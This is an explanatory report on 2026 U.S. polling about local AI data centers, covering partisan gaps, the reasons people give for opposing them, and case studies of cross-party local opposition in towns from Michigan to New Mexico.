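| Gallup | March 2–18 | Adults | An AI data center in the local area | 71% opposed; strongly opposed: 56% of Democrats, 48% of independents, 39% of Republicans |
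| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16 – July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | New data centers in the area | 61% opposed, 14% in favor; opposed: 69% of Democrats, 53% of independents, 54% of Republicans |
| Fox News | July | Voters | A data center in the area | Opposed: 60% of Republicans |
| POLITICO/Public First | July | Adults | A data center within three miles of home | Opposed: 53% of Harris voters, 33% of Trump voters |
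| Pew Research Center | July 20 – August 9 | 10,548 adults | Effects of data centers | 54% said mostly bad for the environment |
| Heatmap Pro | August 8–13 | 2,045 registered voters | A data center near home | 75% opposed; net support: Democrats −75, independents −65, Republicans −43 |
| ITIF/Public First | August 8–12 | 2,007 adults | A data center in the community | 46% opposed, 26% in favor |
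| Texas Politics Project | August | Texans | A data center in the community | Republicans split 45% to 43% |
| YouGov | August 28–31 | Adults | Data centers in the community | Nearly two-thirds opposed |
| Rasmussen Reports | November 15–17 | 1,045 likely voters | A data center in the community | 57% opposed, 35% in favor |

Pollsters who repeated a question also found opposition rising. Emerson's figure rose 21 points between December 2025 and July, and Annenberg's rose 12 points in about four months. In POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), published in late October, half of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of home, up from 28% in January. Differences in wording can explain why pollsters' figures differ, but not why opposition rose when each pollster repeated its own question.

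### Why the figures differ so much

Some poll questions make it easy to take no side. In Annenberg's survey, 25% neither supported nor opposed a local data center, while Gallup's results leave room for only a few percent without an opinion. It is fairer to compare only the people who took a side. Among them, opponents made up 81% in Annenberg's survey and roughly three-quarters in Gallup's, even though Annenberg's overall figure for opposition was ten points lower.

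The same adjustment explains much less of the low opposition in ITIF's poll. Only 64% of the people who took a side were opposed, so something else must have kept opposition down. It may have been the wording, since Gallup's question mentioned AI, whereas ITIF listed "a new data center" among ten kinds of development, including housing, shopping malls and solar farms. Public First's methods may also matter, since its July poll for POLITICO found fairly low opposition too.

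Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found in April that 65% of voters opposed building in their local area, compared with 73% or 74% who opposed building near their own homes. POLITICO's three-mile question should therefore have produced more opposition than a question about "your community", but it produced less, so the stated distance doesn't explain POLITICO's low numbers.

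Results also depend on whether a pollster interviews all adults or only voters, because voters tend to follow the news and may be readier to give an opinion. But this can't explain much of the range, since Heatmap and Rasmussen both interviewed voters and their results were 18 points apart.

Many people are answering poll questions about data centers without knowing much about them. In CBS News' June poll, *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026), few respondents said they knew a lot. Opinions this new can depend heavily on how a question is worded, and may be easier to change than views on abortion or guns.

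### Most Republicans are opposed, but Democrats more so

There is good evidence that Republicans and Democrats agree about data centers in the sense that most people in both parties oppose having one nearby. Gallup and Annenberg both found majorities opposed in every party group. Fox News found a majority opposed among Republicans, and Heatmap's figures imply one too. The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a June survey of about 3,200 adults by the National Security Institute at the University of Virginia, also found majorities opposed in both parties, with 65% opposed overall.

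The exceptions are POLITICO's July poll and the Texas poll, but neither found that Republicans welcomed data centers. In POLITICO's poll, a third of Trump voters opposed one within three miles, and the rest included people with no opinion as well as supporters. Republicans in Texas were about evenly divided. Overall, the polls suggest that most Republicans nationally would rather not have a data center nearby, but that this majority is smaller and less certain than the Democratic one.

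State polls show similar variation. A University of Massachusetts Lowell poll found 72% of Maine voters opposed, and Fox News found 65% opposed in Ohio, Pluribus News reported. Opposition was 47% in both Georgia and California, though in California that was still almost twice the share in favor. In Virginia, which has had data centers for longer than most states, 69% of voters said in 2023 that they would be comfortable with a new one in their community, but 35% said so when asked the same question later, according to The Spokesman-Review.

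Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette Law School poll in Wisconsin, told Pluribus News that data centers were the issue on which Democrats, Republicans and independents were most likely to agree. "Data centers don't have a partisan friend," he said.

Both parties lean against data centers, but nearly every poll that reports party figures shows a large difference between them, which is compatible with Franklin's remark. Annenberg found a gap of 15 points between Democrats and Republicans. Heatmap found a gap of 32 points in net support, far more than sampling error could produce even with the smaller samples for each party. Gallup found that 56% of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39% of Republicans, and people with strong feelings are more likely to attend a zoning hearing.

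Republicans and Democrats differ less in votes than in surveys. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026) found that restrictions on data centers passed easily in November both in places that had backed Trump and in places that had backed Harris.

### The gap between the parties has grown

The Washington Examiner reported that opposition in POLITICO's polls rose between January and July from 33% to 53% among Harris voters, but only from 26% to 33% among Trump voters. The gap between the two groups grew from 7 points to 20. Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, described attitudes as more negative and more polarized. Public First also reported in *The opposition to data centers* (2026) that support has fallen most among Democrats.

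This is the best evidence on the trend because the same pollster asked the same question both times. A comparison between different pollsters also suggests that the partisan gap widened. In an earlier Navigator Research poll, in which a third of Americans were unsure, net support for a local data center was plus 15 among Republicans and minus 5 among Democrats, a gap of 20 points. The gap in Heatmap's August poll was 32 points. The two polls asked different questions, so this is only rough support.

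*One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reported on a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center. The poll found that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the increase, according to the article. The agreement in its headline is about local effects. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) described public worry about electricity prices, power outages and water supplies, and support for regulating data centers.

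In Navigator's polling, more Republicans used to favor a local data center than oppose one, but most now oppose one. Democrats have moved even further toward opposition. The gap between the parties may not grow much more, because Democrats' net support is already minus 75, which means at most about 12% of them still favor a local data center. Much of any further shift would have to come from Republicans and independents.

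Voters' views of the parties could keep Republicans and Democrats from agreeing on data centers. In POLITICO's October poll, nearly half of Americans said Republicans were the party more eager to build data centers, up from 38% in January, and 44% said Democrats were the party that would stop them. Voters often adopt the positions they associate with their own party, and Trump has been telling Republicans that data centers are good for them.

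Supporting a nearby data center hurts candidates of both parties about equally. In the October poll, 41% of people said this would make them less likely to vote for a Republican, and 39% said the same of a Democrat. Opposing one helps Democrats more, with 47% saying they would be more likely to support a Democrat who did so and 36% saying the same of a Republican. But 46% of Americans didn't know where their own House candidate stood. A poll by the Rainey Center, a policy organization, found that voters trusted the two parties equally on data centers, at 38% each.

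### The parties differ more about the country than about their own towns

Americans object less to data centers in the country as a whole than in their own community. YouGov found at the end of August that 51% thought new data centers were bad for the country and 20% thought they were good, while nearly two-thirds opposed them in their own community.

The parties also differ more clearly on whether new data centers are good for the country as a whole. In an Economist/YouGov poll that ended on June 1, opinion on this question was net negative by 46 points among Harris voters and by 10 points among Trump voters, according to The Common Sense's *Americans Divided On New Data Centers* (2026).

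ITIF found an even sharper split in August when it asked whether America should build more data centers for training AI models. People who planned to vote Republican supported this by 46% to 24%, while people who planned to vote Democratic opposed it by 41% to 29%. But when ITIF asked about nearby land with no other viable use, 44% of the Republicans and 56% of the Democrats said they would rather leave it empty than put a data center there.

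Many Republicans apparently want the country to have more data centers but don't want to live beside one. Trump's remark that other places want them fits this view, but it offers little help to a Republican candidate in a district where someone has proposed one. The view also suggests that many of the conservatives who help block individual projects would not support the Sanders bill.

Republican opinion on the national question isn't firm, though. The polling company Morning Consult asked whether the United States should stop building data centers to reduce electricity demand or keep building them and increase the electricity supply. The public preferred stopping by 45% to 38%, and Republicans also preferred it, according to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*. ITIF's question made people think of AI and Morning Consult's made them think of electricity,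 which probably explains much of the difference.

Trump's argument about foreign competition has not persuaded most voters. In a Rainey Center poll, 48% preferred protecting local electricity and water, even if more data centers went overseas, while 28% preferred making it easier to build them in the US. Annenberg's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good to the country's ability to compete with China.

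### What people object to

Republicans and Democrats describe their objections in similar words. "Water" and "power" were the most common words among opponents in both parties in the National Security Institute's June survey. "Environment" was also common in both, but much more so among Democrats. Pew Research Center (2026) found the same pattern in January, when 50% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans said data centers were mostly bad for the environment. The gap was smaller on home energy costs (44% to 33%) and local jobs (18% to 12%).

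In April, Gallup asked people to explain their views in their own words. Half of opponents mentioned data centers' use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic or better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher bills. Supporters mostly talked about the economy, and 55% mentioned jobs.

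Researchers disagree about whether these answers reveal the real objection. In a survey Stephen Ansolabehere designed for Harvard's Salata Institute, YouGov asked 1,000 people in November 2025 about four projects in their area: a data center, a petrochemical plant, a car factory and a large e-commerce warehouse. YouGov also asked how such a facility would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life.

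Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports a poll in which 40% supported a local data center and 32% opposed it. Support was lower than for a factory or a warehouse, but much higher than for a petrochemical plant. Two-thirds expected electricity prices to rise, but expectations about quality of life were twice as important as those about prices in explaining support. Ansolabehere concluded that people judge data centers as they judge "other big industrial projects nearby", by weighing benefits against burdens.

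The National Security Institute reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2026. It ran a survey experiment that compared data centers with landfills, distribution warehouses and nuclear power plants. Each person was randomly assigned one version of a question, so differences between the groups' answers should come from the version they saw. The researchers concluded that people judged a landfill, warehouse or nuclear plant on its own advantages and disadvantages, but judged the AI industry as a whole when asked about data centers.

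This design is better than an ordinary poll at showing that people treat data centers differently from other buildings, because the researchers randomized the facility. It is weaker evidence that dislike of AI is the cause. The researchers could not randomize people's opinions of AI, and someone who distrusts AI may also distrust large companies or worry more about the environment.

Other surveys support the institute's view. Public First found that people who think AI is bad for society are much more opposed to data centers. They also tend to be more negative about other kinds of development, but the gap is far wider for data centers. In ITIF's poll, net support for building more data centers in America was plus 18 when they were for uses such as online banking and video streaming, but minus 2 when they were for training AI. A streaming center can be as large and noisy as an AI center of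 the same capacity, so the difference must come largely from what people think of AI, or from an assumption that AI centers use more resources.

Annenberg's survey makes it harder to attribute the rise in opposition to a growing fear of AI. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points between spring and summer, while the share of Americans expecting AI to harm the country barely changed, going from 42% to 39%. Heavy AI users were much more hopeful about AI than people who never used it, yet 60% of heavy users opposed a local data center, compared with 64% of nonusers.

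The findings can be reconciled if opinions of AI help explain who opposes data centers but not why the number of opponents has grown so much in a year. People who already disliked AI in 2025 may not have known what data centers were for until they learned from months of protests and news coverage. The Harvard survey came before most of that coverage, when respondents may still have thought of a data center as just another large building.

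### Few opponents live near a data center

The Pew Research Center found that living near a data center made little difference to people's views. Fortune (2026) reported that only 8% of opponents live near one, but this is weaker evidence because few Americans of any opinion do. Redmond Channel Partner (2026), a technology trade publication, quotes a survey report's conclusion that opposition has more to do with AI, big technology companies and economic fairness than with proximity.

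These findings are evidence against the charge of NIMBYism, but they don't disprove it, because a person who lives 50 miles from the nearest data center may still object only to one proposed across the road. Change Research found that opposition was eight or nine points higher when the site was near a voter's home than when it was somewhere in the local area. That difference is small compared with the 65% who opposed the more distant site.

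The findings also mean that most opponents learned about data centers from the news, social media or other people. Supporters of the industry take this as evidence of misinformation. It could equally mean that people have judged data centers by what happened in other towns.

### What might change opponents' minds

In October Trump urged developers to pay communities a "dividend" and wrote that unpopular data centers became "extremely popular when a financial deal is struck". In its June survey, the National Security Institute had asked people to imagine a technology company negotiating a deal with their local government to give every resident a one-time tax rebate. The 2,642 people who did not already support a local data center then said how large the rebate would have to be to win their support.

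The median answer was $10,000, rising to $50,000 among people with household incomes above $150,000. Another 22% of the non-supporters would accept only a payment above $1 million, and some would accept no payment at all.

Taken literally, the poll answers imply that a $10,000 rebate would raise support from about 17% of adults to nearly 60%. The institute estimates that paying it to everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million. That is a large sum for a county but only 4% of the price of a $6 billion project like the one in Festus, which lends some support to Trump's argument.

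The survey question was hypothetical, and people who expect to bargain have a reason to name a high price. Others may promise support in a survey and change their minds when they see the site plan. The 22% who held out for more than $1 million amount to about 18% of all adults, slightly more than the share who supported the company at the start. They would probably include many of the people who organize petitions and attend hearings.

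When the Rainey Center told voters that modern data centers recycle water and reuse it for up to a decade, net support rose by 31 points. The group concluded that the opposition rests on misinformation. The result shows that water is a serious concern for many voters, but it is weak evidence of how they would respond in a real dispute, where an opponent would reply that recycling water takes more electricity.

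More voters support putting conditions on data centers than support either building them freely or stopping them altogether. The Rainey Center found that 66% of voters would require a community benefits agreement before construction. In Virginia, nearly eight in ten registered voters wanted data centers to pay extra fees for the electricity demand they create, and more than 70% opposed their sales tax exemptions, according to The Commonwealth Times' *VCU POLL* (2026). Public First found that the most popular policies dealt with costs, although a pause was also popular.

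Support for bans is less solid than it looks. Echelon Insights found that respondents favored a local ban by 52% to 33%, but the result flipped when the question offered the alternative of allowing construction under certain conditions. In a May survey by Caltech, more people supported a state ban than opposed it in every state except Wyoming and Alabama, but some respondents did not realize that a state or national ban would also stop a data center in their own county.

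A majority for a ban therefore includes many people who would accept a data center on better terms. They can vote with committed opponents against a bad proposal, but may stop opposing the project once the developer improves its offer.

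## How people from both parties work together locally, and where they divide

According to the headline of Kolhatkar's article, the fight against data centers is bringing Americans together. Polls record only individual opinions, so testing that claim requires looking at what people do at town meetings, on petition drives and in court.

News reports use "coalition" for three things. Republicans and Democrats may share an opinion without meeting. They may act in parallel, as when farmers speak at a hearing while an environmental group sues over the same project for its own reasons. Or they may organize jointly, planning together and sharing the work. Only joint organizing makes a cross-partisan coalition. Parallel action can also stop a data center, but it doesn't require people to trust one another or even talk.

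### Traverse City and other Michigan towns

Ryan Wagner founded a hunters' club in northern Michigan, owned a MAGA hat and once created a Facebook page called "Freedom from Tyranny". When preparations for a data center began in his town, Kalkaska, he joined forces with Seth Bernard, a left-leaning musician and environmental activist. Both worried about the river where Wagner fishes and, as fathers, about AI chatbots, according to Tavernise's New York Times article *Opposition to Data Centers*. Wagner also worked with Mitch Distin, a biologist and a Democrat, and the two went to a rally in Traverse City. When a conservative friend dismissed the liberal opponents as "stinky hippies", Wagner replied that he guessed he was one too.

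In Mason, near Lansing, Paula Caltrider and Rita Leolani Vogel teamed up against an ordinance that they said favored data centers. Town leaders said they were only trying to regulate the centers. Caltrider, who voted for Trump and runs a Facebook page called Michigan for Jesus, had once blocked Vogel on Facebook in a quarrel over a drag brunch. Vogel, a former city council member, is a "Never-Trumper". The term usually means a conservative who rejects Trump, so the two may have worked together across a divide within one party.

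Elsewhere in Michigan, Republicans and Democrats plan strategy together in Signal chats and on Facebook pages. People in the private chats have to trust each other not to leak the plans. Residents have also learned to obtain government documents, gather signatures and raise money for lawyers.

Tavernise cites a count of at least 50 Michigan towns that have passed measures to pause data centers. Tavernise doesn't say what became of the Kalkaska proposal or the Mason ordinance, so it is hard to know how much these partnerships achieved. They did affect Wagner, who still calls himself conservative but no longer feels Republican. But he is only one person, and he may not be typical, because reporters look for unusual friendships.

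### Murdock and Cass County, Nebraska

In the summer of 2026, conservative farmers and the state chapter of the Sierra Club filled the firehouse in Murdock, a town of about 275 people, to argue for slowing data center development. Labor leaders opposed a slowdown.

No company had announced a data center in Cass County, but residents could see signs of one. The energy company Tenaska was considering taking options on more than 1,300 acres along Highway 75, and activists feared this would lead to a data center with its own gas plant. The data center operator CyrusOne controlled nearly 400 acres near Plattsmouth, according to Weissert and Montoya Bryan. The widened highway leads to Omaha and Lincoln, and the Missouri River is close enough to supply water.

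In August the Cass County board voted 5–0 to stop issuing permits for data centers for 12 months (Adams, 2026, *Cass County Board of Commissioners unanimously vote for data center moratorium*). Many other Nebraska counties had already paused (Ronen, 2026, *Cass County joins data center moratorium push*). The moratorium may freeze Tenaska's plans, but CyrusOne keeps control of its land, and the moratorium will expire in the summer of 2027 unless the board acts again.

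Weissert and Montoya Bryan call the people in the firehouse an "unlikely coalition". The farmers and environmentalists there did more than share an opinion, since they made the same case in the same room. But the report describes no joint committee, fund or petition, and it doesn't link the meeting to the board's vote. The farmers and the Sierra Club may have planned their campaign together, but the evidence shows only that they acted in parallel.

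### Matagorda County, Texas

On June 11, 2026, Texas's Republican agriculture commissioner and the Democrat seeking the office both spoke at a forum in Bay City, on the Gulf Coast. A residents' group, Matagorda County Against Data Centers, hosted the forum at the county fairgrounds.

When Sid Miller appeared with Clayton Tucker, he had already lost the Republican primary to Nate Sheets, whom Governor Abbott had endorsed, so the two men were not running against each other. The appearance was less risky for Miller because he had no more elections that year. He had also called for a moratorium in May, so he wasn't adopting Tucker's position in order to appear with him.

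Before the event, Miller played down any partnership. He told The Texas Tribune that he had accepted the residents' invitation before he knew Tucker was coming, and that he was "not coming to be bipartisan". He added that he would never endorse a Democrat, "but this guy, he's right on the issue". Their staffs did talk to make sure the forum ran smoothly.

Sheets attacked Miller for touring the state with "my communist opponent" (Turcios, 2026, *Sid Miller To Appear With Democratic Candidate At Data Center Forum*). A Republican who still had to win a primary might not have appeared with a Democrat.

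The residents worked together, running a group, a petition and a forum. The two politicians acted separately, though they happened to share a stage. The residents' party loyalties are less clear, but their invitation to both men suggests they wanted support from both parties.

The Matagorda County group has had more trouble than Cass County's opponents in turning support into a decision, because Texas counties have little power over land use and the county can't refuse the projects. Robert Paterson, a land-use professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the state treats counties as "rural toddlers that can't be trusted with full powers". ABC13's *Two data centers proposed for Matagorda County, residents pushing back* reports that Cheryl Wilkins, a member of the group, asked at the forum what would happen to the water table when farmers already could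 not get water to their crops. Residents were told that the developers would not need city water.

### Sand Springs, Oklahoma

After the city annexed 827 acres of ranchland for a secret project that turned out to be a Google data center, opponents formed the Protect Sand Springs Alliance. Many of the project's opponents had voted for Trump three times, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. One of them, Brian Ingram, put a sign on his front lawn that read "Jesus Was Born on Ag Land".

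The council approved the rezoning 6–1 in February 2026. The alliance then tried to recall three of the councilors who voted for it, according to Tulsa Flyer (2026). OK Energy Today's *Data center recall fails* (2026) reported that organizers submitted more than 1,600 signatures, but the city clerk ruled that this was not enough. Some of the people living closest to the site are in Osage County, outside the city limits, and city officials told them they had no voice in the decision.

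The opponents have also gone to court:

- The alliance sued in January to overturn the annexation, Tulsa Flyer (2026) reported.
- In August a judge dismissed a lawsuit that the alliance and others had filed in March, ruling that they lacked standing, meaning the legal right to sue. The judge gave them 20 days to file a corrected version, according to McCracken (2026), in *'Project Spring' is one step closer for Sand Springs after judge's dismissal*. By then Google had bought the land.
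- In October the state's Republican attorney general, Gentner Drummond, asked to join the alliance's challenge to the annexation. Drummond argues that the state can bring the case even if the residents can't.
- Land Legacy, a conservation nonprofit, is suing separately to enforce an easement, a permanent restriction on how part of the land may be used.

Drummond's argument is about a narrow strip of land that Sand Springs annexed in 1966. The city used it to connect itself to the ranch, and Oklahoma law forbids cities from using such strips solely to reach other territory. The city says that the strip had other public purposes and that the deadline for challenging it passed long ago. A hearing on the city's motion to dismiss is due on December 22, according to *Drummond seeks to join Sand Springs data center annexation fight* (Allen, 2026).

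Land Legacy's case could be harder for Google to overcome. In 2013 the family that owned the ranch gave Land Legacy an easement on about 270 acres and took a tax deduction for a donation worth $3.8 million. Michael Patton, who runs Land Legacy, says in The Frontier's *‘David against an army of Goliaths’* (2026) that the protected land forms a ring around the property, and that no road may cross the ring. If a court agrees, Google could own the middle of the ranch and have no way to reach it. Patton says the family has tried to redraw the boundaries to make the project fit.

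The alliance is clearly joint organizing, but it is weaker evidence of cooperation between Republicans and Democrats, because the accounts emphasize its Trump voters and don't identify any Democrats working with them. The dispute is between conservative residents and officials in a conservative area. Land Legacy has acted in parallel with the alliance, while Drummond would join the same case if the judge agrees.

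### Doña Ana County, New Mexico

Project Jupiter, the Oracle and OpenAI complex near the Mexican border, has opponents in both parties, many of whom worry about water. In May 2026 the US Supreme Court approved a Rio Grande settlement that calls for pumping less groundwater and retiring irrigation rights in southern New Mexico, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Farmers were being asked to give up water after the state had already let the project use water from a new well for construction.

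The state issued that permission in October 2025 as an emergency authorization. The Center for Biological Diversity asked the New Mexico Supreme Court to stop it, and on August 23, 2026, the court suspended the authorization until it could consider the case (New Mexico Supreme Court, 2026). The court also halted an air-permit proceeding that another environmental group, New Energy Economy, had challenged. Willis reported in Organ Mountain News that neither order decided who was right.

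The pause lasted less than a month. On September 17 the court unanimously rejected both challenges, according to KUNM's radio news update *FRI* (2026). *Water can flow again for construction of massive Project Jupiter data center* (Kinsey, 2026) reported that the project had regained access to groundwater.

The Center sued again on November 19, this time in a lower court. It objects to the state's decision to let Santa Teresa Capital sell water for construction under an emergency provision. State law normally requires public notice, a chance to protest and a hearing before water goes to a new use. The sale involves hundreds of millions of gallons meant for irrigation, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges New Mexico’s OK of Water for Project Jupiter Construction* (2026). The group wants the site to stop using the water until the state has followed those steps.

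Oracle says closed-loop cooling will keep the finished complex's water use low, but that doesn't address a complaint about water used during construction. The company also plans to install sensors that would help local farmers save an estimated 21 million gallons a year. At that rate, saving even 200 million gallons would take more than nine years.

Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a water lawyer who ran for the county commission as a Republican, says farmers, ranchers and business owners "across the political spectrum" call her with their worries. Representative Melanie Stansbury, a Democrat, asked for a public accounting of the project's water (Office of Rep. Stansbury, 2026). Jesus Rodriguez, who runs a very small farm, drove more than four hours to protest in Santa Fe and blamed both parties for caring only about money.

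All of them put pressure on the same project within the same few months, but the reports describe no common plan. An election campaign, a lawsuit, a congressional inquiry and a street protest can reinforce one another without anyone coordinating them. These partnerships also might not last. A group that wants water left in the river and a lawyer who represents irrigators could easily be on opposite sides of the next case.

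### Monterey Park, California

Monterey Park's voters banned data centers in June, with 86% in favor. The city leans left, and the measure's stated aims were to protect air quality, drinking water and public health, according to Talking Points Memo. A majority that large probably included many of the city's Republicans. But people can vote the same way without working together, so the result is better evidence of a shared opinion than of joint campaigning.

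The same article describes Box Elder County, Utah, where Trump won nearly 80% of the vote in 2024. Conservative residents there oppose the county's 40,000-acre project because they worry about the shrinking Great Salt Lake and resent the project's tax breaks. They agree with the voters of Monterey Park about data centers, but the two groups live in different states and don't have to work together.

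| Place | Who took part | What they did | Outcome by early December 2026 | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalkaska and Traverse City, Michigan | A conservative hunter, a left-leaning musician and a Democratic biologist | Campaigned together | Unclear for Kalkaska | Joint organizing across parties |
| Cass County, Nebraska | Conservative farmers and the Sierra Club | Spoke up at the same meeting | 12-month moratorium | Parallel action, perhaps more |
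| Matagorda County, Texas | Residents, a Republican official and a Democratic candidate | Held a forum and a petition drive | County has little power to refuse | Joint organizing by residents; parallel action by politicians |
| Sand Springs, Oklahoma | Residents, a conservation group and the attorney general | Recall drive and lawsuits | Recall failed; hearing due December 22 | Joint organizing, mostly among conservatives |
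| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | A Republican lawyer, environmental groups and a Democratic member of Congress | Separate campaigns and lawsuits | Court challenges failed; new suit pending | Parallel action |
| Monterey Park, California | City voters | Voted | Permanent ban | Shared opinion |

### How partisans manage to cooperate

Most successful groups ask for one local thing. In Cass County, a 12-month pause suits both a farmer who never wants a data center and Ken Winston of the Sierra Club, who expects companies to build them somewhere. In Sand Springs, the alliance's president, Kyle Schmidt, said the fight was "not even so much about the data center" as about the secret annexation, according to KRMG's *Sand Springs city council approves rezoning for proposed Google data center*. People can object to how the city treated them regardless of their views on AI.

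A narrow demand, such as rejecting a rezoning, lets people from both parties take the same side for different reasons. Data Center Watch found that Republican officials tend to talk about tax breaks and strain on the grid, while Democrats talk more about the environment. But a group formed around a narrow demand may have no next step once it wins or the developer meets the demand.

A petition's wording can make it easier for people who disagree on other issues to sign. *MAD*, the Matagorda group's petition, begins with the county's wildlife, beaches, fishing, farming and hunting, then warns of noise, pollution and higher electricity costs. Both a hunter who distrusts environmentalists and an environmentalist who dislikes hunting could sign it, whereas terms such as "climate justice" or "woke Big Tech" would have driven one of them away.

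Gathering signatures gives opponents a reason to meet. Outside Coweta, Oklahoma, Allen Prather dressed as Santa and set up a petition table by the road, where drivers pulled over in their pickups and signed without having to state a party. Petitions can also have legal force, but only if enough eligible people sign, as Sand Springs residents learned.

Jennifer Corpus, who organizes protests in Hanover County, Virginia, called data centers a unifying issue because people of both parties "just don't want it" (*People are protesting AI data centers, and it's scrambling political lines*, Michigan Public, 2026). Keeping national politics out is harder, because a group that wants attention will be tempted to invite politicians, who bring party politics with them. In Lubbock, Texas, organizers of a petition for an 18-month moratorium gave most of one meeting to Tucker. Lubbock Lights reported that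 the meeting grew heated when a man swore at the mayor, and that the organizer restored calm and closed with a prayer.

The Kalkaska partners handled national politics by blaming both parties, which let each man criticize his own side without feeling that he had joined the other. They were angry at Michigan Democrats for giving data centers tax breaks and at Trump for opposing state regulation of AI.

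Local groups also learn from one another. Michael Bommarito, a former technology worker in Michigan, published the handbook *How to Fight a Data Center*. Evan Sutton, a communications consultant, helps connect opponents around the country. Their work makes it easier for new groups to start, though groups that use the same handbook don't necessarily belong to one organization.

### Unions, landowners and willing towns

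Labor leaders came to Murdock to speak for data centers. Mike Gage, who heads Nebraska's main labor federation, the Nebraska State AFL-CIO, worries that AI is replacing some workers. But he told Weissert and Montoya Bryan that data centers are also "a very big opportunity for some small communities", bringing construction work first and some longer-term jobs later. Heather McKenzie, who works in labor relations in Lincoln, hopes data centers will persuade skilled young people to stay in Nebraska. She thinks many people oppose them because "it's being sprung on them", which is close to the opponents' complaint about secrecy.

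This disagreement divides the Democrats' usual base. Environmental groups and unions often support the same candidates, but construction unions have a reason to oppose a moratorium. If one town refuses a project, their members can travel to a site in the next county. A statewide or national halt would remove that option, which may be why the building trades prefer Shapiro's conditions to the Sanders bill.

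Farmers are divided too. Developers in Cass County sometimes offer $40,000 an acre. At that rate, the roughly 1,300 acres that interested Tenaska would bring $52 million, compared with $13 million at the usual price. Diesel has become more expensive and soybean exports have fallen during Trump's tariff dispute with China, so some farmers need the money, and some landowners have already sold.

Selling land for a data center can divide neighbors, because one family can retire comfortably while the family across the road gets none of the money and keeps farming beside a construction site. In Sand Springs, the owners of a ranch asked the city to annex it and then sold it to Google. Rick Plummer, who raises roping horses next door, compared the developer's promises to chocolate icing on a dog turd. Party loyalty does little to settle these disputes, since the seller and the neighbor may well vote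 the same way.

The disputes can put pressure on local elected officials. Mike Burdge, one of the Sand Springs councilors the alliance tried to remove, supports the data center because he expects it to bring industry and jobs. Lise Blades, a high school teacher and trustee in Lyon Township, Michigan, told Tavernise that state officials had lured data centers with tax breaks and then left small townships to deal with them, adding, "We have nothing."

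Some towns are glad to have a data center. Emily Hoeven, a columnist for the San Francisco Chronicle, expected the host towns to be the angriest and found the opposite. Ellendale, North Dakota, has come to accept its data center, according to California Sun's *Emily Hoeven on the inversion of AI’s discontent* (2026). Hoeven's column takes its title from a quotation, "We were a dying little town". A town that is losing people may judge a data center differently from one whose residents moved there for the quiet. Ellendale's experience suggests that fear can fade after construction, but towns that accept data centers may have been more willing from the start.

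### The Black organizers who started earlier

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) traces much of the current fight to Memphis and to local Black-led groups, including Young, Gifted & Green and Memphis Community Against Pollution, that fought xAI over its pollution and the lack of public oversight. Many accounts of the backlash begin instead with the surprise of Trump voters joining environmentalists.

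Mahoney sees these groups as part of a much longer struggle over who benefits from industry and who lives with the pollution. The groups want protection from dirty air and a real say in whether companies build data centers near them. Rural conservatives who defend zoning hearings want much the same power. The NAACP, the civil rights organization, took up the issue nationally in early 2026 with a "Stop Dirty Data" conference in Washington that included a bus tour of Northern Virginia's data centers.

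Petitions that avoid divisive subjects can help partisans cooperate, but they may leave out racism, which these organizers consider central to the problem. Jamil Davis, who organizes for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that companies choose "marginalized and predominantly Black communities". A white farmer may think the same company is targeting rural people. They could work together on electric bills, which Davis says voters bring up almost every time. But a coalition that treated its concerns as new would overlook people who had been fighting for years.

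### How party politics could break up the alliances

Opposition to data centers could become partisan, as opposition to fracking did. Fracking extracts gas by forcing water into rock at high pressure. Alex Beauchamp of Food & Water Watch, who worked on New York's campaign to ban it, told the climate news organization Grist that "a lot of Republicans were really up in arms about it in the beginning." New York banned fracking in 2014, and Beauchamp expected other states to follow. But gas lobbyists and Republican officials presented the campaign as an environmentalist attack on energy and working people, and the issue split along party lines. Only five states have a ban today.

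Megan Mullin, a public policy professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, says partisanship tends to "overwhelm everything else" once an issue attracts broad political attention. Sheets's attack on Miller was an early example. Data centers may be harder to turn into a party issue, because conservative Republicans are closer to Democrats on them than moderate Republicans are. The same article cites a survey in which 53% of conservative Republicans opposed a local data center, compared with 44% of moderate Republicans. That helps explain why someone like Wagner became an activist. A Republican campaign against "green" opponents would therefore have to attack some of the party's most loyal voters.

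Violence could also divide people. In the spring of 2026, an Indianapolis councilman said someone had fired 13 shots into his home and left a note reading "No Data Centers" after he voted for a data center. Nobody was hurt. Opponents in Mason and Kalkaska argued with officials and with each other but worked through meetings and petitions, and one shooting in Indianapolis is weak evidence about them. The shooting could still make neighbors afraid to speak for a project, or officials afraid to vote for one.

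### What the counts show

Data Center Watch counted 833 opposition groups in 49 states, according to The New Republic. Talking Points Memo put the number at more than 800, opposing about 1,500 planned data centers. These counts are good evidence that the opposition is national and goes beyond answers to polls. They don't show which parties the members support or how large the groups are, and a group could be a dozen neighbors with a Facebook page or a statewide organization with lawyers. They also don't show how many groups work together, and Talking Points Memo describes the opposition as "a series of distinct fights".

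The New Republic reported that officials and campaigners had proposed 141 moratoriums at all levels of government, and that dozens of cities had adopted temporary bans, including Birmingham, New Orleans and Tulsa. Because proposals can fail and moratoriums can expire, Heatmap Pro's broader count of more than 530 places is better evidence of how many governments have responded to data centers than of how many have refused them outright.

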